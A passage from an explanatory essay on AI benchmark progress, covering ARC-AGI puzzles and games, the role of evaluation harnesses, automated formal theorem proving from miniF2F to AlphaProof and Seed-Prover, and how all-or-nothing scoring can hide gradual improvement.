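Later experiments with very small networks show that this approach can work with little computing. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and no training before the test. It starts each puzzle with random parameters, trains for about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and solves 20% of an evaluation set from the original benchmark. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and repeatedly revises a draft answer, scored 45%. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that reached nearly the same score after an hour and a half on a single graphics card.

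These results nearly fill a missing cell in the two-by-two table, the one for a new method with very modest resources. GPT-4o, which scored 5%, roughly fills the opposite cell, the old method with vast resources. Graphics cards good enough for CompressARC were probably available by about 2020, so someone with the right idea could have equalled that year's contest winner.

However, the comparison favours the small networks. Their developers built them for grid puzzles, whereas GPT-4o was a general-purpose model that worked mostly with text. Vakde also measured his score on public puzzles, which developers can study while they design their systems. A fairer test of adaptation would compare two networks with the same preparation and let only one keep learning at test time.

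### Writing programs and checking them

A second approach returns to program search but uses a language model to propose the programs. The model writes many candidate programs from the examples. The system then runs each one on the example inputs and discards or revises any that produce a wrong output. In the invented task, a program that fills whole columns would pass Example 2 but fail Example 1. The language model could then use the errors in the output to improve the program.

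This resembles the change that AlphaGo made to tree search. The 2020 programs tried every chain of operations in turn, while a language model starts with the ones that look promising. The system can also check each program by running it on the examples, which isn't possible when a model writes down an answer directly. The check is imperfect because a program can fit two or three examples by accident and still give the wrong answer on the test.

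Several of the prize-winning papers of 2025 used versions of this method. Eric Pang's system wrote programs in Python and built up a library of useful pieces as it went. Jeremy Berman's wrote its candidate rules in ordinary English, which allows vaguer ideas but needs another call to a language model to carry them out. Chollet and colleagues call both these systems and test-time training *refinement loops*. In each, a program attempts the rule, gets feedback from the examples and improves its attempt. These systems store the rule as text, while test-time training stores it in the weights of a network.

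### The o3 result

In December 2024 ARC Prize tested o3, a *reasoning model* from OpenAI. Reasoning models learn, mainly through reinforcement learning, to write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. They also transformed results in mathematics at about this time. ARC Prize ran o3 on 100 unpublished tasks at two levels of computing:

| Attempts per task | Score | Cost per task |
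|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

The costs are estimates based on the price of a later model, because OpenAI released a different version of o3. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task.

In both settings, o3 wrote about 56,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt, so the more expensive run made more attempts rather than reasoning longer in each one. It used about 172 times as much computing power and solved 12 more of the 100 tasks.

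OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training tasks, or about 300 puzzles. The rules allowed this, since Chollet had published these tasks so that systems could learn the format and the basic ideas behind it. But it weakens the comparison with earlier language models. ARC Prize had not tested o3 without this training, so its results cannot show how much the training contributed.

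Chollet, who had long doubted that larger language models would get far on his benchmark, called o3 a genuine breakthrough. He argued that it also confirmed his view about scale, writing, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." He thought o3 succeeded because it could search through many possible chains of reasoning and so construct a new procedure for each puzzle, though he admitted he was speculating about how it worked inside.

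There is also a good case for calling o3 a product of scale. It was built on a large pretrained network, and even in the cheaper setting it wrote more than 300,000 tokens per puzzle. Its score rose further when it was allowed more attempts. A prediction in 2020 that bigger models with bigger budgets would eventually solve ARC would have been at least partly right.

The two sides disagree about what GPT-4o would have scored with o3's computing budget, and ARC Prize's report does not include that experiment. Chollet is probably right that it would have scored much less than 75.7%. Far larger pretraining runs had gained only five points in four years, and a model needs some training in using long chains of reasoning before extra length helps much. But this training would have helped much less without a strong language model and a large computing budget for each puzzle. The new method and the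 computing seem to have depended on each other. Chollet and colleagues come close to saying this in their 2026 report, where they credit both the invention of long chains of reasoning and their scaling.

The o3 test led ARC Prize to require a cost alongside every score, because systems can now score higher by using more computing power. Chollet had set out to measure how efficiently systems learn, but until then the leaderboard had recorded only whether their answers were right.

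### ARC-AGI-2

With the original puzzles close to saturation, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format but more complicated rules. At least two members of the public solved each task, and the average person scored 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The released version of o3 scored only 3% on the new puzzles at medium effort. At high effort it returned answers to 15 of the 120 tasks, so ARC Prize warned readers in *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* not to rely on that result. The fall from 75.7% to 3% exaggerates how much harder the new puzzles were, because the released model was different from the one tested in December and ran with a smaller budget than the largest budget used then.

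The winning team in the 2025 contest, NVARC, built on the ARChitects' 2024 system and made heavy use of synthetic data. It scored 24.03% at $0.20 per task. The ARChitects replaced much of their old system with a new kind of network designed for two-dimensional grids, and came second with 16.53%. Synthetic data is especially valuable here because the public training set has only 400 tasks, while a program can generate a practically unlimited number of new puzzles with correct answers. The two teams made other changes too, so the 7.5-point gap is only a rough guide to the value of the extra data.

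By then, commercial models were ahead of the contest entries because they could use far more computing. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per task. The company Poetiq built software that had the same model repeatedly check and revise its work, which raised the score to 54% and the cost to $31 per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5% by July 2026, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

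ARC-AGI-2 therefore never had a plateau in the sense used here. Scores on the original benchmark took five years from its release to pass 85%, while scores on its successor did so within about fifteen months. The new puzzles mainly required better versions of the methods that had ended the first plateau.

Chollet and colleagues argue that part of this rise comes from a new form of contamination, which arises because reasoning models do well only in areas that their training data covered thoroughly. Keeping the test tasks secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still become familiar with ARC puzzles in general by training on thousands of similar ones. A high score then reflects preparation as well as the ability to learn something new, a mix Chollet had tried to avoid in 2019.

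Contest entries caught up in 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed the contest's 85% target and that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the secret tasks. Faisal attributes the year's progress to adaptation at test time and to symbolic reasoning, in which a program manipulates explicit rules.

An earlier entry shows why combining the two can help. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a system with no neural network. It searches for the shortest program that explains the examples, using built-in pattern detectors to guide the search. It scored 13.33% on public tasks, using about 30 seconds of one processor's time per puzzle. When Case and Danger combined it with NVARC's network, the pair scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC had won the year before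 with 24.03%, though on a different set of secret tasks. Since the combined score was higher, the two systems were probably solving partly different puzzles.

All the winning entries can run offline, without calling commercial models during the test. The contest also limits how much computing an entry can use during the test, so more computing at that stage is unlikely to explain much of the rise from 24% to 91% in one year. Better methods, more synthetic data and stronger freely available models are more plausible explanations, and teams could use as much computing as they liked to prepare their systems beforehand.

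### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* introduced a third version that replaces puzzles with games. An agent has to explore each environment, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. It sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of allowed actions, but isn't told what the objects are or how to win. This brings back the exploration problem of Montezuma's Revenge.

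For each level of an ARC-AGI-3 game, an evaluator compares the number of actions the agent took with a baseline from first-time human players, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the baseline. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public games, although people have solved all of them.

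Scores rose sharply within months. The best model scored 0.51% in March, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in early July. Later that month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, as ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the *harness*, the software around a model that controls its inputs, memory and available actions.

### Why the harness mattered so much

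OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had drawn attention to the harness in July. OpenAI's researchers wondered why GPT-5.6 Sol could finish long commercial video games but failed at simple two-dimensional puzzles. They found two problems with how the official harness handled the model's memory, and changed a setting to deal with each.

- *Retained reasoning.* The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. Suppose it had worked out that stepping on a blue tile opens a door. On the next turn it would see that it had stepped on the tile, and would have to work out the connection again unless it had written it down. With retained reasoning, earlier thoughts stay in the conversation.
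- *Compaction.* The official harness kept only the last 175,000 characters of the conversation and dropped anything older. A single screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell there was room for only about 42 screens. With compaction, the model summarises older material before it disappears.

Together, the two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth. Most of that reduction came from not having to figure out the game again on every turn.

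ARC Prize replied that official scores use one standard set-up for every company's models to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both positions are reasonable. If every company supplies its own software, nobody can tell whether a better score comes from the model or from the engineering around it. But a single set-up is neutral only if it suits all models equally well, and OpenAI had trained its models to rely on their earlier reasoning. Removing that reasoning tested them under conditions they would rarely face in normal use.

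ARC Prize now publishes scores for two harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines them. The Standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. The results for OpenAI's two models nearly make up a two-by-two table of model and harness:

| Model and games | Notes only | Reasoning kept, history condensed |
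|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unpublished games | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, unpublished games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the effect of the model with that of the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, both with the worse harness. The model therefore accounts for a gain of about 55 points, and the better harness added another 37. Astra with the worse harness even outscored Sol with the better one, on games that had been harder for Sol.

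ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares runs with different amounts of reasoning. With the Standard harness, Astra's score fell from 62.7% at maximum effort to 38.6% at medium effort, but with the Provider Adapter it stayed above 98% at both. TNW adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. That run should have had very little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the adapter's benefit probably came from keeping a usable record of the game.

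The better memory also saved money. Astra's run with the Provider Adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for its best run with the Standard harness, so more computing clearly did not make the difference. Within the Standard harness, higher reasoning effort also usually lowered the cost, because the model finished games in fewer actions.

Other teams got large gains from software that did more than improve the model's memory. Zeng and colleagues designed a harness called Schema, which has a model write the rules of each game as a program. It tests the program against what has happened so far, corrects it, and uses it to plan. In July, with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Schema scored about 99% on the public games. That figure is inflated because the team used the stronger model to rerun any game with a score below 80 and kept the better result, and because it could study the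 public games in advance. Still, it shows that models available two months before Astra could play these games very well with the right support.

Astra used a similar technique without being told to, whereas Zeng and colleagues had built theirs into the software surrounding the model. ARC Prize observed that Astra described the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. This helps to explain why Astra did so well even with the Standard harness.

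Writing code helped small models as well. Entries in the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest again had to run offline. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs led at the end of June with a small language model that plays by writing and running Python programs. Faisal reports that the team went on to win with 72.56%. The contest's best paper described an agent that keeps a complete history of what it has seen and done, and searches that history with code.

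### Scores in December 2026

These are the latest scores on ARC-AGI-3 for the leading model from each of three companies that has results for both harnesses:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Faisal reports a score of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with the Standard harness. ARC Prize's list of results gives 97.72% and does not name the harness. It is almost certainly the Provider Adapter, because the listed scores for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match their known scores with that harness.

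Which model leads depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points when models must rely on their own notes, and GPT-6.2 leads by two points when the software preserves their reasoning. Scores with the Provider Adapter are now so close to the ceiling that they barely separate the best models, while the Standard harness still leaves room for improvement. ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

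## Formal mathematics: too few proofs to learn from

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a programming language, with enough detail for a computer to check every step. This check is quick, reliable and stronger than the one the ARC puzzles offer, so a program that searches for proofs can always confirm when it has found one.

Despite this advantage, programs could prove only a few of the easiest olympiad problems until 2024. They had few human-written formal proofs to learn from, and there was no limit to what they could try at each step of a proof. Progress accelerated when programs began to generate their own training examples and keep those that a proof checker accepted.

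### How formal proofs work

Most of the programs described here write their proofs in the language Lean. The user states a theorem and applies *tactics*, small programs that each advance the proof by a step, for example by simplifying an equation. After each one, Lean shows what is left to prove. At the end, Lean's kernel checks the whole proof.

*MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) gives a simple example, which is to prove that *ab* ≤ 1 if *a*² + *b*² = 2. The proof uses the fact that (*a* − *b*)² cannot be negative. Multiplying it out gives *a*² + *b*² ≥ 2*ab*, so 2 ≥ 2*ab*. Lean has a tactic that can do the rest of this argument automatically, but only if it is given the right facts, such as the one about (*a* − *b*)². That expression does not appear in the problem, so the prover has to generate it. A search through a fixed list of tactics failed on this problem, while GPT-f, an early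 language-model prover, succeeded.

A Go program chooses from about 250 legal moves, but a theorem-proving program has no such limit, because a tactic can contain any expression. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) points out two more ways in which proofs are harder to search than games. A tactic can split a theorem into several parts, all of which the program must prove. A bad tactic can also leave a part that is impossible to prove, and the program may waste much of its time on it, whereas a weak move in Go doesn't necessarily lose the game.

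A network trained on enough proofs might learn which steps are promising, but there were few formal proofs to train on. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) put the largest collection, in a language called Isabelle, at less than 0.6 gigabytes. Lample and colleagues had 24,000 theorems in another language, Lean. People could not easily write more, since formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture alone had taken over 20 person-years.

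### Wu's method

Geometry had its own tradition of automatic proof. In 1978 the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published a method that turns geometry into algebra. For example, to prove that an angle drawn in a semicircle is a right angle, we can place the ends of the diameter at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Any other point (*x*, *y*) on the circle then satisfies *x*² + *y*² = 1. The angle at that point is a right angle if (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1) + *y*² = 0, which simplifies to the same equation, so the theorem is true.

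An olympiad problem translates into many equations, and Wu's method systematically eliminates their variables until it is clear whether the conclusion follows. With enough time and memory, it can settle any problem that translates into such equations, but it doesn't produce a proof that people can easily follow.

Wu's method was still the best published approach in January 2024, according to *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's tests, it solved ten of 30 geometry problems set since 2000 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, with up to 48 hours per problem. The average contestant would have solved about 15 and the average gold medallist about 26.

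There is little evidence that this was a plateau of more than four decades. Trinh and colleagues had only just assembled the 30 problems, so there is no record of best scores for the earlier years. Computers also became far faster after 1978, so Wu's method would almost certainly have solved fewer of the problems on the machines of its time.

### How AlphaGeometry works

Trinh and colleagues introduced AlphaGeometry, which combines a deduction engine with a language model:

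1. *Deduce.* The engine applies geometric rules to the given facts until it can derive nothing new. It also solves equations about angles, ratios and distances.
2. *Suggest.* If the engine has not reached the conclusion, the language model proposes an *auxiliary construction*, such as a new point or line.
3. *Repeat.* The engine tries again with the enlarged diagram.

For example, to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC where AB = AC, we can add the midpoint D of BC. The triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so their angles match too. The deduction is routine once D is added, but D isn't in the problem statement. Programmers had been writing rules for choosing such constructions since 1959.

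A language model could learn from examples which points to add to a diagram, but few suitable human proofs existed. Trinh and colleagues generated examples by working backwards. Their program drew nearly a billion random diagrams, and the engine derived facts about each one. For each fact, the program traced which parts of the diagram the proof had used. If the proof needed a point that the statement of the fact did not, the program removed that point from the problem and made adding it a step in the solution.

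The generation process ran on 100,000 processors for three days and produced about 100 million different theorems with proofs, 9 million of which included an auxiliary construction. The language model had only 151 million parameters and was trained without any human proofs.

### What each part of AlphaGeometry added

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the 30 problems. Trinh and colleagues also tested the engine with other sources of suggestions, and with and without the algebraic reasoning that they had added to an older design:

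| Source of constructions | Older engine | Engine with algebra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 14 |
| Hand-written rules | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-4 | | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry's language model | | 25 |

The better engine with hand-written rules solved 18 problems, so about half of the improvement over Wu's method, which solved 10, needed no neural network. Trinh and colleagues gave that system a similar amount of computing to AlphaGeometry, which makes the comparison fair. GPT-4, a general-purpose model, added only 1 problem to the engine's own total, while the small model trained on synthetic geometry added 11, so the right examples mattered more here than broad knowledge.

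AlphaGeometry still did well with fewer resources. It solved 21 problems with a fifth of the training data, and the same number with all the data but a search that kept only 8 candidate lines of construction open instead of 512. It also solved 21 when its model was trained only on proofs with auxiliary constructions, which suggests that the model chose better constructions if it had first learned how the engine reasons.

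### A baseline that was too low

Three months later, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues reran Wu's method on the same 30 problems, using a laptop (*Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, 2024). It solved 15 rather than ten, even though they could not translate four of the problems into the software's format. Fourteen of the 15 took less than five seconds each. On the problems the method failed to solve, the laptop ran out of memory within five minutes.

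Sinha and colleagues then ran Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's deduction engine, with no language model, and counted a problem as solved if either succeeded. The two together solved 21 problems, which reduced AlphaGeometry's lead over the best system without a neural network to four. The lead might shrink further, because the researchers did not add the hand-written rules that had raised the engine's own score from 14 to 18.

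But the improved baseline relied on the engine's algebraic reasoning, which came from the AlphaGeometry project, so the result of 21 was not available before 2024. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry missed, so together they solved 27, slightly more than the average gold medallist.

The 30 problems also made geometry look closer to solved than it was, because they included only problems that AlphaGeometry's language could express. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that AlphaGeometry solved 54% of all the IMO's geometry problems since 2000, while its successor, AlphaGeometry2, solved 84%. *Seed-Prover* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company ByteDance, describes a similar program, trained on 230 million synthetic problems, that solved one more problem than AlphaGeometry2 on a set of 50.

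### miniF2F from 2021 to 2023

Outside geometry, the main benchmark was miniF2F, which Zheng and colleagues released in 2021. It has 488 problems in algebra, number theory and related topics, from school exercises to the IMO, and half of them form the test set. People translated each problem into formal languages by hand.

These are some of the main results on the test set:

| Date | System | Attempts per problem | Score |
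|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | GPT-f | 8 | 29.2% |
| February 2022 | GPT-f, retrained on its own proofs | 64 | 36.6% |
| May 2022 | HyperTree Proof Search | 64 | 41.0% |
| October 2022 | Draft, Sketch, and Prove | 100 | 39.3% |
| 2024 | InternLM2.5-StepProver | 256 | 65.9% |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 8,192 | 88.9% |
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | Varies | 99.6% |

The meaning of "attempt" varies by row. For HyperTree Proof Search it was a search of up to 5,000 steps, while for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 it was a single written proof. Draft, Sketch, and Prove used Isabelle, whose automatic tools differ from Lean's, so Jiang and colleagues caution against comparing its score directly with the Lean results.

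The formal language can greatly affect how many problems a model solves. GPT-f solved 24.6% of the problems on the first attempt in Lean but only 1.3% in Metamath. Metamath has no tactics, so even simple arithmetic takes many steps.

Part of the early rise came from making more attempts at each problem. Before Lample and colleagues' model had learned from any of its own proofs, it scored 35.3% with 64 attempts, six points above GPT-f's score with eight. Learning from its own proofs added another six points.

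The case for a plateau in this period depends mostly on the two years after May 2022. In the eight months before that, scores rose steadily by 12 points from a low base. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) lists three leading results from before July 2024. The highest is 43.4%, just 2.4 points above HyperTree Proof Search, which would be a stall of about two years. But the list is incomplete and leaves out systems that used Isabelle, so the real curve may have been less flat. The evidence supports a slowdown at most, and it is much weaker than the evidence for a plateau in protein structure prediction.

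Errors in the benchmark further complicate the comparison. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found discrepancies between the formal and ordinary-language versions of more than half the problems. Some formal statements were false or contradictory, and later teams often tested their programs on corrected versions.

### Borrowing from ordinary mathematics

Formal proofs were scarce, but textbooks and websites were full of ordinary ones. Jiang and colleagues tried to use this larger supply. In their method, a person or a language model first drafts a proof in ordinary language. A language model then turns the draft into a formal outline with gaps, and an older automatic prover fills the gaps.

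The automatic prover alone solved 20.9% of the problems, and with outlines based on human drafts it solved 39.3%. The quality of the draft mattered little. Drafts from a model with 8 billion parameters raised the score to 35.3%, and drafts from one nearly 70 times larger raised it to 38.9%. Without any draft the method still scored 34.0%, so most of the gain came from dividing the problem into smaller steps.

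This approach made better use of existing knowledge but did not increase the supply of formal proofs. If a program could write correct proofs for new problems, it could learn from them.

### Learning from the proof checker

The method that provided this supply is a loop:

1. *Translate.* A language model turns problems from ordinary language into formal statements.
2. *Attempt.* A prover tries to prove each statement, usually many times.
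3. *Check.* The proof checker accepts or rejects each attempt.
4. *Retrain.* The prover trains on the accepted proofs and starts again.

A prover's early attempts mostly solve easy problems. Training on those solutions makes it slightly better, so it solves some harder problems in the next round and learns from those too. AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way, but every game of Go starts from the same empty board, whereas a prover needs a large supply of problems that are neither trivial nor hopeless.

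OpenAI's *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020) had already combined a language model with a proof checker and trained part of the system repeatedly on the results of its searches. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022), GPT-f practised on problems that included 327 statements people had formalised for the purpose, and eventually proved 100 of them. The paper suggests that the set had too few problems of intermediate difficulty to prepare the program for the hard ones.

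Lample and colleagues tested whether retraining a model on its successes helped more than giving it extra attempts. On a collection of mathematical identities, the retrained model solved 91%, while a model that was never retrained solved at most 36% with a similar number of attempts.

Automatic translation was also in use by 2022. Jiang and colleagues cite an Isabelle prover whose score rose from 29.9% to 35.2% when it learned from its own proofs of automatically translated problems. So the full loop of translating problems, proving them and learning from the proofs existed two years before AlphaProof showed how much it could achieve.

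### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses a network of 3 billion parameters. Hubert and colleagues first trained it on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then on human-written Lean proofs, which contained only about 5 million tokens of tactics. They also adapted a Gemini language model to translate about a million problems into 80 million formal statements, many of which were different versions of the same problem.

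Many translations were wrong. The translator got 60% of 50 representative IMO problems right on its first try. The errors did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement that AlphaProof could practise proving or disproving.

During training, a scheduling program chose which statements AlphaProof attempted. It favoured new statements and those AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and it allotted more search to statements AlphaProof had failed to solve. The network learned from every proof and disproof that Lean accepted.

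Hubert and colleagues measured performance with different amounts of computing per problem. The unit is time on a single TPU, Google's specialised AI chip:

| Computing per problem | miniF2F | Past IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days, with extra training | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days, with extra training | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

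The IMO column excludes geometry. The Putnam is a difficult contest for university students. The miniF2F results use a version the team corrected.

In the last two rows, AlphaProof continued to train on the problem it was trying to solve. A language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler cases and possible intermediate steps, and AlphaProof ran its usual learning loop on them. This resembles test-time training on ARC puzzles, but it used far more computing power.

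After its main training, AlphaProof scored 96.3% on miniF2F with two minutes of computing per problem, so extra computing hardly mattered there. On the IMO problems, 360,000 times as much computing raised the score by 25 points. The final network solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 steps of search. Earlier versions, which had less training, could not match that even with vastly more search.

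AlphaProof used about 100,000 TPU-days for translation and another 80,000 for the main learning loop. That is more than a hundred times the 1,360 chip-days, on older chips, that Lample and colleagues used to train their best model for miniF2F. AlphaProof also had a much larger network and thousands of times as many practice problems.

These differences make it hard to credit the loop alone. The loop was already working in 2022, when it added about five or six points. The main changes after that were more problems and more computing to practise on them, and the larger supply of problems depended on language models that could translate reasonably well. Nobody has published an experiment that separates these causes by running AlphaProof's loop, with its full computing budget, on only the few hundred problems that people had formalised by 2022.

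### Reasoning, model size and repeated attempts

Other laboratories reached high scores in 2025 with language models that reason in ordinary language before writing a proof. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) used a general-purpose model to divide hard problems into smaller ones and a small prover to solve them. They joined the solutions into complete proofs, trained a model on these proofs and the reasoning behind them, and improved it further with rewards from Lean.

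They tested two sizes of model, each with and without written reasoning. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the scores on miniF2F were:

| | Proof only | Reasoning, then proof |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 75.0% | 82.0% |
| 671 billion parameters | 78.3% | 88.9% |

Reasoning alone added 7.0 points and size alone 3.3, but together they added 13.9, so each added more with the other than without it. The table probably understates the benefit of size, because the small model had learned partly from proofs that the large one found.

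Making thousands of attempts helped, but it does not explain the progress since 2022. The small model without written reasoning scored 55.5% on its first attempt, whereas HyperTree Proof Search had scored 41.0% after 64 long searches.

ByteDance's Seed-Prover used its attempts more efficiently by revising them. It writes a proof as *lemmas*, or intermediate results, which Lean can check one at a time. When a proof fails, Seed-Prover keeps the lemmas that passed and uses Lean's error messages to repair the rest. It solved one 2022 IMO problem on its lightest setting, which is roughly equivalent to 64 to 256 separate attempts. Without revision, the same problem took 8,192 attempts.

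For the hardest problems, Seed-Prover first proposes about 5,000 statements that might be true and tries to prove or disprove each one. After several days it may have thousands of proved facts, and it uses a few hundred of the most promising in the main proof. *Seed-Prover* reports that the system proved more than half of the problems in PutnamBench, a collection of problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. Three months earlier, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved 49 out of 658.

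### Olympiad results

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. The score is only loosely comparable to a student's because AlphaProof needed two to three days for each problem, and experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand.

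Both of the problems they missed were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. This had also been AlphaProof's weakest subject on past IMO problems. It solved 20% of the combinatorics problems, compared with over 70% in both algebra and number theory. Its translator was also weaker in combinatorics, translating a third of problems correctly, compared with about four-fifths in algebra. AlphaProof may therefore have had fewer good practice problems in combinatorics, though the subject could simply be harder for it.

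A year later, Seed-Prover and its geometry program solved five of the six problems. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores on that year's contest, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*.

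### Research mathematics in 2026

By then, AI could formalise mathematics on a scale that had been impractical for people. In October 2026, Axiom Math announced a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents working under the company's staff formalised it in 24 days and found errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments, according to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*.

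On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no version for human readers. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres also cites a Quanta Magazine account that describes months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. AlphaProof, by contrast, had worked alone at the IMO.

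The next day, the proof passed four checks, described in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already examined the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched the statement in Mathlib, and several independent proof checkers accepted the proof.

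The first and third of these checks address the problem that affected miniF2F. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to make sure the statement means what they intended. For the Riemann hypothesis, they had to examine only one short statement, whereas AlphaProof's 80 million practice problems were far too many for anyone to read.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately confirmed the result and a more general version of the hypothesis that Alpöge's code also proves. A shortened proof of 76,000 lines, available by 25 November, also passed Rubinstein's checks. He is using AI to write a guide for mathematicians. Its second version has 265 pages and reduces the argument to thirteen statements, which it does not yet prove in ordinary mathematical language.

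## Flat and rising curves that mislead

A benchmark score can stay flat while AI systems get better at the task. Published results can also improve for years without any improvement in the best systems. Formal mathematics gave small examples of both. A proof with one wrong step scores zero, however good the rest is, and AlphaGeometry's lead looked larger than it was because the first test of Wu's method understated that method's ability. Researchers in other fields made the same mistakes on a much larger scale.

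### When every step has to be right

Suppose that a task takes *n* steps, that a system gets each step right with probability *p*, and that one mistake ruins the answer. If the mistakes are independent, the system completes the task with probability *p*ⁿ. These are the results for tasks of 5 and 20 steps:

| Success per step | Score on 5-step tasks | Score on 20-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 0.004% |
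| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

On a test of 100 twenty-step tasks, a system whose accuracy per step rose from 60% to 80% would go from no correct answers to about one. Raising that accuracy to 99% would take its score to 82%. Someone who saw only the scores would see a plateau and then a breakthrough, even if the system had improved steadily. The early progress would be much easier to see on five-step tasks.

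Real mistakes are rarely independent, and many systems can fix some of them. If a system with 80% success per step can check each step and retry it once after a failure, its success rate rises to 96% per step and from 1% to 44% on twenty-step tasks. This probably helps explain why Seed-Prover gained so much from keeping the lemmas that Lean accepted and repairing the rest.

ARC puzzles and formal proofs require a completely correct answer, so some gradual progress could have failed to show in their scores during flat stretches. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the plateaus in speech recognition and protein structure prediction, because word error rate counts individual words and GDT gives credit for every amino acid that is roughly in the right place.

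### Sudden jumps in language models

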